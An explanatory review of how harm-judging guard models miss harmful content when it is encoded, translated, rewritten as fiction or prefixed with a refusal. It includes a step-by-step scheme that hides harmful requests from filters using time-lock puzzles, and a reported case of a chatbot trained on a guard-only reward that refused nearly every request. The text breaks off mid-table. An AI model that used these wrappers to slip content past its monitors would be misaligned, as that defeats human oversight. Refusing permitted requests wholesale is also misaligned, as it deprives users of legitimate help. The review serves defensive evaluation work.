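# Making harm judges robust to obfuscated and translated responses: methods, measured gains and costs

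## What is a harm judge, and why does it miss harm in disguised text?

A harm judge is a model that classifies responses from another model, usually a chatbot, as harmful or harmless. AI developers rely on judges because chatbots produce far more text than people could check. Judges make more mistakes when the form of a response changes but its content stays the same. A judge that flags dangerous instructions in plain English may miss the same instructions when they are encoded in Base64 (a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols), translated into Arabic, or spoken by a character in a novel.

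Some proposed fixes clean or translate the text before the judge reads it. Others change the judge itself, by training it on disguised or multilingual examples or by having it write an analysis before its verdict. A few give the judge more to read than the response alone. These fixes can catch harmful text that the judge would otherwise miss, but they take more computation and time and can lead the judge to flag harmless text.

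### Guard models, prompted judges and reward models

A harm judge usually receives the response, the request that led to it, and a statement of what counts as harm. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, defines its judge as a function c(x′, y), where x′ is the response and y describes the harmful behaviour that the tester tried to bring about. The function returns 1 if the response carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The average of c over all attempts is the attack success rate, the standard measure of how vulnerable a model is to attack. Every harmful response that the judge wrongly scores as 0 lowers that average and makes the tested model look safer than it is.

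Most of the judges in this literature are guard models, which are usually small language models trained for this one task. Llama Guard 3 (from Meta, 8 billion parameters), WildGuard (from the Allen Institute for AI, 7 billion) and ShieldGemma (from Google) appear in many studies. A typical guard model returns one word, safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) introduced a family of guard models that take the safety policy, a list of harm categories and the dialogue as input. They return a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, along with the category of harm and, for responses, whether the response is a refusal. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

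A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given a rubric, or written criteria for its verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter evaluation model from Atla, as a prompted judge. The prompt contained the request, the response, the question whether the response was harmful, and a short description of what "yes" and "no" meant. The model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict. An evaluator can change the rubric in a minute, without retraining the model.

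In practice, these kinds of judge overlap. The HarmBench judge, for example, is a guard model developed from a prompted judge. Mazeika and colleagues first tuned a prompt for GPT-4 against human labels. They then had GPT-4 label 10,000 to 15,000 responses at a time, collected the cases where a smaller model (Llama 2 13B) disagreed, and retrained the smaller model on them. After 15 rounds, the smaller model agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of a validation set of about 600 responses, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 prompt and 66.9% for the first Llama Guard.

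A reward model outputs a score instead of a verdict. Developers use the score to train another model or to pick the best of several candidate responses. Many reward models score helpfulness, some score harmlessness, and some mix the two. A reward model works as a harm judge to the extent that it scores harmful responses lower than harmless ones. It has no built-in cut-off between safe and unsafe, so measuring its error rates requires either choosing a threshold or comparing scores in pairs.

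### Where judges work

A judge may score a safety test, filter a live system, or supply the reward in training. Qwen3Guard has served in all three roles. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), on the safety of medical models, uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to score responses. The Qwen Team built a separate version for live filtering and also used Qwen3Guard as a source of reward in training.

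Evaluators often know which disguise a response uses because they chose it. If a test asks a model to answer in Base64, one line of code can turn the answer back into English before the judge sees it. Code can exactly reverse encodings and most character substitutions, but translating a response back only approximates the original. No program can remove the story around a set of instructions without changing the instructions.

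A live filter sits between the model and the user, and must work out from the text alone whether anything is hidden and by what method. It must also try the same decoding on ordinary traffic. The filter has little time, because chatbots show their answers word by word. Most open guard models read only complete responses, so the operator must either hold the answer back or show text that no judge has checked. The live version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by labelling each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it.

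When a harm judge is used in training, the other model learns to maximise the judge's output. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, with a reward of 1 whenever Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The chatbot was tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, which it answered without first writing out its reasoning. The share of responses that a larger Qwen model counted as safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A different reward, which added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, brought refusals down to 5.3% in the same test, with 86.5% of responses safe. Under the first reward, refusing was the easiest way to satisfy the guard, but a harmful answer in a form that the guard failed to recognise would have earned the same full reward. The experiment did not test whether the chatbot would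 learn to write such answers.

### Four families of wrapper

A wrapper is a change of form that keeps the harmful content. The table shows the four main families of wrappers applied to a harmless sentence, "The soup is hot."

| Family | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding (here Base64) | The soup is hot. | VGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgaG90Lg== |
| Altered characters (here Cyrillic letters in place of e and o) | The soup is hot. | Thе sоup is hоt. |
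| Another language (here French) | The soup is hot. | La soupe est chaude. |
| Fiction or role-play | The soup is hot. | "Mind your tongue," said the innkeeper, as steam rose from the soup. |

An encoding leaves no English words visible in the text. One kind is a cipher, which replaces or shuffles letters by a rule. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neither of two guard models blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful requests in any cipher they tried. Much of this literature also treats requests rewritten as computer code as encodings.

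Altered characters have almost the opposite effect. A person sees ordinary English in the second row of the table, but a language model receives different symbols and splits them into different tokens. Besides look-alike letters, this family includes invisible characters between the visible ones and stray accents added to them.

How well a judge handles a response in another language depends largely on how much of that language was in its training data. Fiction leaves every word readable, but the judge has to decide whether the story changes what the text is. Sometimes it does, since a thriller in which someone builds a bomb offstage is not a manual. Text disguised with encodings or look-alike letters should get the same label as the plain text, but two careful people can disagree about how to label a story.

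### Error rates and the robustness gap

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the judge passes as safe. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful. Detection is the complement of the false negative rate: a judge that misses 10% of harmful items detects 90%. The robustness gap compares detection on the same harmful content before and after a wrapper goes on:

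robustness gap = detection of plain text − detection of wrapped text = false negative rate (wrapped) − false negative rate (plain)

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested five guards on requests to models that take both images and text. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language but only 43.4% of the same requests written as a code-completion task, a robustness gap of 54 points. One guard, Llama Guard 3, showed no gap, blocking 94% in either form. But it also blocked 61% of harmless requests in the code form, against 10% in plain language, so much of its detection in the code form may have been a reaction to the code rather than the harm. A robustness gap therefore means little without the false positive rate on harmless text in the same wrapper.

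Many papers report a single F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (another name for detection). F1 is convenient for ranking judges and shows differences between languages. In the Qwen Team's comparison, for example, WildGuard scores 74.5 out of 100 on English responses and 44.4 on Arabic ones. But F1 doesn't show which error changed, since a fall can come from more missed harm, more false alarms, or both.

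### A change of style is enough

The clearest demonstration that judges miss harm in disguised responses changes only the style of the response, without a cipher or a foreign language. In a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, Eiras and colleagues randomly drew 100 responses, half harmful and half harmless, from a public set of 300 human-labelled responses in the JailbreakBench benchmark. A second model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each response as a bullet list, a formal news item and a literary story, under an instruction to keep the meaning, keywords and information. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels agreed with them at a rate of 1.0 for the lists and stories and 0.99 for the news items, so by human judgement the harmful responses were still harmful.

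The judges' verdicts moved much more:

| Judge | Missed harm: original | Lists | News | Stories | False alarms: original | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

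The storytelling style raised the HarmBench judge's false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36, or from 6 to 18 misses among the 50 harmful responses in the sample. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. (The paper gives the rise in WildGuard's false negative rate as 0.12 in the text but 0.10 in the table.) Bullet lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms there, so part of the change is a general shift towards answering "safe". The HarmBench judge missed 12 more harmful responses and flagged only 4 fewer harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 shifted the opposite way and flagged more of the harmless stories.

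The sample is so small that a single response changes either rate by 0.02, and the WildGuard result depends on only five responses. Binary labels can also miss changes introduced by the rewriting, since a response can become vaguer and less useful to a criminal when it is turned into a story, yet still be labeled harmful by a human annotator. The threefold rise for the HarmBench judge is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact figure of 0.24 is uncertain.

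Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate edits that add text to a response to mislead the judge but leave the harmful content in place. Each of the four judges missed more harm under at least one such edit. In the worst case, WildGuard missed all of the harmful responses, although it had been the most accurate judge on the original ones. A judge's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects harm when someone is trying to fool it.

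### Misses that the rubric requires

Some misses are correct under the judge's own criteria. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as an instance of a harmful behaviour only if, among other criteria, it is "in English, or otherwise easy for English-speakers to identify". Their example of an acceptable exception to English is working malicious code with comments in another language. They used the same criteria to label responses by hand and in their judge's prompts.

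Under this rule, a judge should answer "no" to a harmful response in Base64 or Thai. The human labels followed the same rule, so a judge could reach 93% agreement with them while ignoring every foreign-language response. Mazeika and colleagues also tested their judge on three unusual kinds of response (refusals that turn into compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text about some other behaviour), but none of these involves a wrapper.

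The rule cannot account for every miss, because text in look-alike letters still reads as English to a person, as does a story in English. Other criteria on the list may matter for stories, however. They also exclude responses that are vague or that discuss a behaviour without carrying it out, and a narrative about a crime can look like discussion. The human labels in *Know Thy Judge* came from a different benchmark, so some of their disagreement with the HarmBench judge may come from differences in criteria. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

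The right repair therefore depends on the type of judge. With a prompted judge, the evaluator can delete the sentence about English and run the test again. The HarmBench judge was trained on thousands of labels that GPT-4 produced under the rule, and a new sentence in the prompt may not undo that training. Decoding or translating the response first avoids the rule, because the judge then receives English text.

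### Judging a response and judging a request

Much of the evidence on wrappers comes from tests on requests, because many filters screen what the user types before the model answers. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) measures detection at the input and the output separately, and one of its detectors works only on requests. Screening requests and judging responses are overlapping tasks, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

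A judge must decide whether a request is harmful based on what the user seeks, and whether a response is harmful based on what it delivers. *The Forgotten Shield* gives an example in which a user asks how to make a bomb, the assistant declines, and Qwen3Guard labels the exchange safe. Qwen3Guard also has a category for attempts to override a model's instructions, which it applies only to requests.

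In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the intent the same. A chatbot, Gemma-4-31B, refused 344 of them in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer one. Four guard models that saw only the soft requests passed between 153 and 321 of the 344. Yet for 297 of the 344, two independent graders both rated at least one of the chatbot's answers harmful. The responses contained evidence of harm that the wording of the requests had concealed. However, the graders had an advantage over a live filter because they compared each answer with the original request, not the softened one.

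A response is also usually longer than a request. HarmBench lets the tested model write up to 512 tokens, while a request may be a single sentence. The extra length gives the judge more evidence, but it can also surround harmful passages with more harmless text. The judge of a response can look at the request too, which helps when the response is unclear on its own. For example, "Use the second one, but heat it slowly" could be about soup or explosives. If the request is also in a wrapper, it may be no easier to read than the response.

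The last difference limits the attacker. Anyone can encode a request without error by running a program, but the model has to write an encoded response itself, token by token, and if it garbles the encoding, nobody can use the result. Mazeika and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that a model under an attacker's control can get past an output filter by writing encoded text. The risk depends on what the model can write. Large current models write fluent French and passable fiction, so an attacker can always use those disguises, but the model may be unable to write a cipher unusual enough to get past the judge. However, a guard model is often much smaller than the model it screens, so the larger model may well be able to write a cipher that the guard cannot read.

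Benchmark scores do not establish whether requests or responses are harder to judge. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, all ten guard models have a lower average F1 on English responses than on English requests: 83.9 against 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard, 79.9 against 85.8 for WildGuard, and 70.7 against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. On the Chinese benchmarks, nine of the ten score higher on responses, including Llama Guard 3, which scores 62.2 on responses and 45.6 on requests. The request and response test sets contain different items and follow different labelling policies, so the comparison reflects the choice of benchmark as much as the difficulty of the task.

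## Can the judge not read the text, or does it read it and let it pass?

A judge that passes a harmful response written in Base64 may be unable to decode it, or may have decoded at least part of it and returned "safe" anyway. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues try to separate these two failures. Harmful content is unread if the judge never recovers it, and unenforced if the judge recovers it but still passes it. A false negative rate counts both as misses without distinguishing them.

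Which repair a developer should choose depends on whether the guard cannot read the content or reads it and leaves it unenforced. More training on verdicts (which texts to call safe and which unsafe) can correct a guard that leaves content unenforced. It does little for unread content, because a guard that cannot tell an encoded bomb recipe from an encoded soup recipe has no basis for a better verdict. Unread content calls for a decoding step before the judge, or for a more capable judge that can decode the text itself. A decoding step would often help with unenforced content too, since guards handle plain text best. Better detection with a decoder therefore does not by itself prove that the guard was unable to read the encoded text.

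### Looking for harm in a guard's activations

Zhang and colleagues examined the internals of two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, but no responses. They put each request through 19 encodings, which in their study include altered characters and reversed word order, and added a sentence before it naming the encoding.

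A guard's activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, between the input text and the verdict. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these activations, so that harmful requests in plain text scored higher than harmless ones. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to the activations from encoded requests. If harmful requests still score higher, the guard has probably turned the encoded text into something close to its internal representation of plain harmful text. A probe fitted on encoded text would be much weaker evidence of this, because it could succeed by picking up any difference between two sets of scrambled strings.

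Zhang and colleagues read the activations at each of 32 layers and at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt, and kept the best of these 64 combinations. The choice of positions follows *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that chat models mainly represent harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens just after it. The two can disagree, so a chat model may represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in guards.

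They took the guard's verdict from the same run, by checking whether it scored "safe" or "unsafe" higher as the next word. They counted a request as read if its probe score was above that of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. This put each harmful request in one of four groups: read and blocked, read but passed, blocked without being read, or neither read nor blocked.

### What the guards blocked

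In plain text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of the 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked 99, though they also blocked 23 and 45 of the harmless ones. Encoding the harmful requests changed the results as follows:

| Form of the harmful requests | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve ciphers and codes (Base64, Morse, Caesar and others) | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
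| Invisible tag characters in place of letters | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Stacked accent marks | 79 | 25 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters (the wide Latin letters of East Asian typesetting) | 85 | 0 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |

The ciphers removed almost all detection. Some indirect evidence suggests that the guards could not read them. A guard's prompt format allows only a verdict, so Zhang and colleagues asked each guard's base model (the general-purpose model behind it) to write out the decoded requests. Llama 3.1 8B failed on every request in 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral 7B failed on every request in 14. The guards seem unlikely to have learned to decode during their safety training, because that training teaches verdicts.

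### How three controls shrank the result

The probe results at first suggested instead that the guards read most of the ciphers and let them through. Zhang and colleagues measured the probe's success by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To check whether a value could be due to chance, they shuffled the "harmful" and "harmless" labels 200 times and compared the real AUROC with the shuffled ones. The probe passed this test on 17 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard. But Llama Guard 3's base model could decode only 7 of the encodings and WildGuard's only 5, so at least 10 of the passes for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard were probably false.

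| Encodings on which the probe still counts as valid | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling test | 17 | 12 |
| After the control for length | 6 | 7 |
| After the control for undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| After the control for repeated items | 3 | 4 |

Length explained most of the false passes. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserved that difference. A rule based only on length would reach an AUROC of about 0.65 without decoding anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, so the shuffled data kept the same link between length and harm.

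Zhang and colleagues used the encodings that the base model could not decode as a control. Whatever the probe detects in those encodings is presumably something other than decoded content, so they required the other encodings to score more than two standard deviations above the controls' average AUROC. In their first analysis, Llama Guard 3 had seemed to read 77 of 100 harmful requests in a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet) and to block none of them. The control removed this finding, the most striking of that analysis, because the base model could not decode the cipher at all.

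The last control tested the probe on requests it had not been fitted on. Zhang and colleagues had fitted it on the plain versions of the same 200 requests they encoded, so a high score could mean that the probe recognised a familiar request. They refitted it on half of the plain requests, tested it on the encoded versions of the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. For full-width letters in Llama Guard 3, the AUROC fell to 0.706, just under the minimum of 0.707, so they dropped that encoding.

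WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests written with stacked accent marks, but it also blocked 44 of the 100 harmless requests written in plain text after the same introductory sentence. Its verdicts on that encoding were therefore a poor guide to whether it had responded to harm. Excluding stacked accent marks leaves three encodings for each guard: look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues treat the last as a comparison case because every word remains legible.

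### Read but passed

For text with invisible characters, Llama Guard 3 read but passed about 8 in 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard about 7 in 100. Before the control for repeated items, the figures were 17 and 23. The new figures varied between the random splits, from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard. For look-alike letters, the averages were 3 and 4, and some splits had no such cases.

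Zhang and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because a probe tested on unfamiliar requests tends to overlook some that the guard has read. The figures also err in the other direction, because the definition of "read" counts a quarter of the harmless requests as read. WildGuard missed 29 of the 100 harmful requests with invisible characters. At that rate, about 7 of the 29 would count as read by chance, which is the number that Zhang and colleagues found. The probe may therefore have been unable to tell WildGuard's misses from harmless requests. The evidence for Llama Guard 3 is better, since 8 of its 17 misses counted as read and chance would account for about 4.

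The guards did recover a good deal of content in these encodings. Across the three that remained, between 63% and 79% of all harmful requests counted as read. But a guard may miss some requests because it recovers their content only faintly, in which case the distinction between unread and unenforced is less sharp than it appears.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the guards blocked text just because it looked encoded. They found almost no requests that were blocked without being read, but for this result they used a looser threshold, under which half of the harmless requests count as read, and left out the control for repeated items. With the stricter threshold and the control, between 7 and 26 requests in 100 were blocked without being read.

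For the ciphers, Zhang and colleagues report the probe's result as "unmeasured", because a linear probe can miss content that a guard represents in a more complicated way. Where the probe works, it shows only that the activations contain information about harm, and the guard's verdict may not depend on that information. Testing this would require removing the information and seeing whether the verdict changes, which Zhang and colleagues name as their next step. Their results also come from one set of English requests and two guards, so the same rates may not hold for responses.

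### Unenforced harm in plain responses

Stronger evidence that a judge can read a harmful response and still pass it comes from a test that used no encoding. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal sentence to harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They counted a failure only if the guard had flagged the original response and then passed the altered one. The guard had already caught the same harmful words, so it could clearly read them.

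The test used 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, a public benchmark. WildGuard caught 67% of the original responses. Adding "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." at the start made it pass more than half of the responses it had caught, or 38% of the whole set. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris.", together changed less than 1% of the verdicts. More complete refusals had a larger effect. "I cannot." changed 5% of the verdicts, while "I cannot fulfill your request." changed 21%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

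Feng and colleagues trace the problem to the labels in the training data. WildGuard's training data contain 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard can therefore reduce its training error by treating the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, whatever comes after it. Two guards whose training data included a wider range of safe responses changed their verdicts on only 5 to 6% of the harmful responses, close to their rates for the control sentences. These guards differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

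Feng and colleagues then found a small set of internal components associated with the error and suppressed them without retraining the guards. The average failure rate across seven guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in detection on ordinary responses. This result provides causal evidence, which the probe study lacks. It also supports working on verdicts when a guard can already read the text, although the researchers corrected one particular error and tested no ciphers.

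### The limit on a judge weaker than the model

When a judge can't read a text, the fix is usually to make the judge more capable, which takes more computation. A guard normally has far less computation than the chatbot it checks. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that a request filter with this disadvantage cannot protect every possible model, however developers train the filter.

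The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a starting number r, and asks for

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. As far as cryptographers know, extra processors do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

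The creator has a shortcut because they know the prime factors of n. Take the primes 7 and 11, so that n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. A solver starts from 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator instead computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and divides the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is then 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are so large that nobody can find them from n, and the creator can choose t to set how long the solver must work.

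An attacker uses the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking one:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. They convert the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the time to solve the puzzle.
3. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each word. The attacker has one write an innocent prompt, such as a request for a poem, with these bits in place of the random numbers.
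4. The target model works back from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful request and answers it.

A filter could tell this prompt from an ordinary one only if it could also tell the attacker's bits from random ones, which takes more time than the filter has. It therefore cannot read the harmful content, or even detect that something is hidden.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. If the puzzle takes t steps, the filter gets about t^ε steps, for some ε below 1. The filter can query the model during its own training but has no access to the model's weights when in use. Harmless prompts must also be varied enough to hide a message in, and the filter must let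 most of them through.

The target model must also carry out step 4. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior". They argue that one such model is enough, because an outside filter ought to work whatever is inside the model. This rules out a filter guaranteed to protect every model, but it does not show that any particular chatbot can be attacked in this way. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore claims more than the theorem proves, as does the 2026 paper's conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The theorem shows that a much faster filter can fail, but not how much computation is enough for a given model.

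The experiments in the 2026 paper use much simpler disguises than the theorem, which is about puzzles that have no shortcut. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak requests (requests written to get around a model's safety training) in plain text and 88% of them in a Caesar cipher. ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%. The experiments show that small guards lack a skill, since they had trouble reading a cipher that a few lines of code can undo with very little computation.

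Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for responses, in which the judge can fail even if it uses more computation than the model. The theorem concerns harm that becomes apparent only after a computation far longer than the model or the judge can perform, as when nobody can foresee a plan's consequences without carrying it out. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to determine. A bomb recipe in Thai or Base64 is easy to recognise once someone has translated or decoded it, so the theorem has little bearing on most of the wrappers researchers test.

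An older paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023), comes closer to the case of encoded responses. It considers a model that encrypts its answer so that the user can decrypt it but the judge cannot, which requires the model and the user to share a secret that the judge does not have. The paper also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would do something forbidden. This matters for chatbots because they write code.

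These results don't rule out a judge with about as much computation as the model, or one that can see the model's activations. They also don't set a minimum error rate on ordinary traffic. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) describe the work of Ball and colleagues as a result about how much computation filters need, since a perfect filter may exist even if no fast one does. For example, if a model's responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter, although nobody could write it out in practice.

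Amer and colleagues also give a lower bound on the loss that deliberate attackers cause. If a share α of all uses comes from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden response past the judge with probability σ, and each such response causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. With one attacker in every 1,000 uses and a success rate of one half, the bound is 0.0005λ, even if the judge makes almost no mistakes on the other 999 uses.

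## How can one tell a better judge from a stricter one?

A developer can make a judge detect more harm in obfuscated or translated responses without making it better at understanding them. Lowering the judge's threshold does this, and so does training it on so many harmful encoded examples that it treats encoding itself as a sign of harm. Only a test on harmless text obfuscated or translated in the same way can reveal this, as with Llama Guard 3's verdicts on requests written as code. A stricter judge flags more of that harmless text, but a judge's understanding can improve without it doing so.

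The false positive rate on ordinary text is a poor substitute for this test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) introduced a guard model for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters. The model flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in plain form, but 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the keyboard set to the wrong alphabet. It also flagged 4.3% of harmless responses in the developers' main Russian test, but 40 of 71 in a second set of role-play replies to jailbreak attempts, including 22 of the set's 40 refusals. It detected 82% of harmful responses in the first set and 78% in the second, so a test on harmful responses alone would have shown little difference.

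A combined score such as F1 can reward strictness. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on the English part of XSafety, a publicly available safety benchmark. Four flagged at least 95% of the harmless items, and three of those four had the three highest F1 scores. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of harmful items in the test. If half the items are harmful, its F1 is 67 out of 100.

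### The share of the gap closed

Papers on wrapped text report their gains as detection rates, F1 scores or attack success rates, which makes the gains hard to compare. The yardstick used here is the share of the robustness gap that a fix closes. It is not a standard measure in the literature:

share of gap closed = (wrapped detection after − wrapped detection before) ÷ (plain detection before − wrapped detection before)

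All three detection rates must be measured at the same false positive rate, which must itself be measured on harmless text in the same form as the harmful text. A share of 0 means the fix did not improve detection, and a share of 1 means the judge now detects wrapped harm as well as it used to detect plain harm.

Evaluators can usually match the false positive rates even when a guard prints only a single word. The guard computes a probability for "unsafe" before printing, and an evaluator with access to that probability can set the threshold it must reach for the text to be flagged. Raising the threshold reduces both detections and false alarms.

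Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge detects 90% of plain harmful responses while flagging 5% of plain harmless ones. A developer then trains it on disguised examples, and an evaluator tests both versions on wrapped responses at two thresholds:

| Version | Threshold | Harmful wrapped responses flagged | Harmless wrapped responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | Original | 40% | 5% |
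| Before the fix | Lowered | 70% | 30% |
| After the fix | Original | 80% | 30% |
| After the fix | Raised | 55% | 5% |

With false positives held at 5%, the fix raises detection from 40% to 55%, which closes (55 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 30% of the gap. At the original threshold, detection rises to 80%, and the fix appears to close (80 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 80% of the gap. But the old judge could have reached 70% without any training if the developer had accepted as many false positives as the new judge produces at that threshold.

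The share can vary with the false positive rate, so it means little unless that rate is reported with it. It is unstable when the original gap is small and undefined when there is no gap. It also leaves out any harm the fix does to detection of plain text, which an evaluator has to report separately. The share measures how well a judge can separate harmful from harmless text in a wrapper, but a live filter that cannot recognise the wrapper has to use one threshold for all text, and its error rates depend on where the operator sets that threshold.

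### When one response in a thousand is harmful

A false positive rate of 5% looks tolerable in a test where half the responses are harmful. In the invented example, the repaired judge with its raised threshold would be right about 92% of the responses it flagged, which is its precision:

precision = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of responses that are harmful, d is detection and f is the false positive rate. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, reads 100,000 responses from a service where one in a thousand is harmful. It catches 55 of the 100 harmful responses and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 92 is correct. At the original threshold it catches 80 and flags 29,970 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 376 is correct. For half of its flags to be correct at 55% detection, it could flag only about 1 in 1,800 harmless responses.

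Most live traffic is plain text, so the number of false alarms depends mostly on the plain false positive rate. The wrapped rate matters to people who, for example, write in Thai or ask for fiction. A judge that is strict about such text may make a service useless to them while hardly changing the overall false positive rate.

Precision is sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate even when harm is much more common than one in a thousand. Oblakov and colleagues scored their guard twice on the same 945 responses, 61 of them harmful, using two versions of their testing software. The second version recorded 15 more false positives and one more miss, which raised the false positive rate from 2.6% to 4.3% and lowered precision from 69% to 57%.

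### An attacker who can choose the wrapper

Most papers give a success rate for each wrapper and then average the rates. An attacker who can try several wrappers needs only one that works. Best-of-suite success measures this. Let s(i, w) be 1 if the judge passes harmful behaviour i in wrapper w, and 0 if it flags it. For n behaviours,

best-of-suite success = (1/n) × Σᵢ max_w s(i, w)

The maximum is 1 if any wrapper in the set gets behaviour i past the judge. Here is another invented case, with five behaviours and three wrappers:

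| Behaviour | Base64 | Thai | Story | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | flagged | flagged | passed |
| 2 | flagged | passed | flagged | passed |
| 3 | flagged | passed | flagged | passed |
| 4 | flagged | flagged | passed | passed |
| 5 | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Success rate | 20% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The three wrappers succeed 27% of the time on average, but an attacker who can use all three gets four of the five behaviours past the judge, a best-of-suite success rate of 80%. The average would be the same however much the wrappers' successes overlapped. If the Base64 and story successes had fallen on behaviours 2 and 3, where Thai already worked, the average would still be 27%, but best-of-suite success would be only 40%. A decoder that handled Base64 perfectly would reduce best-of-suite success in the table to 60%, because the attacker would still have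 Thai and the story.

Adding a wrapper to the set can raise this figure but never lower it, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same set. The figure is also based on the assumption that the model can write every response in every wrapper.

### Four chatbots that look equally safe

Among chatbots, the cost of leaving out harmless text is already measurable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Each request went out once in plain text and once in look-alike Cyrillic letters, after a sentence announcing the substitution. The study measured how often the models refused, and did not test harm judges on wrapped text. The percentages refused were:

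| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
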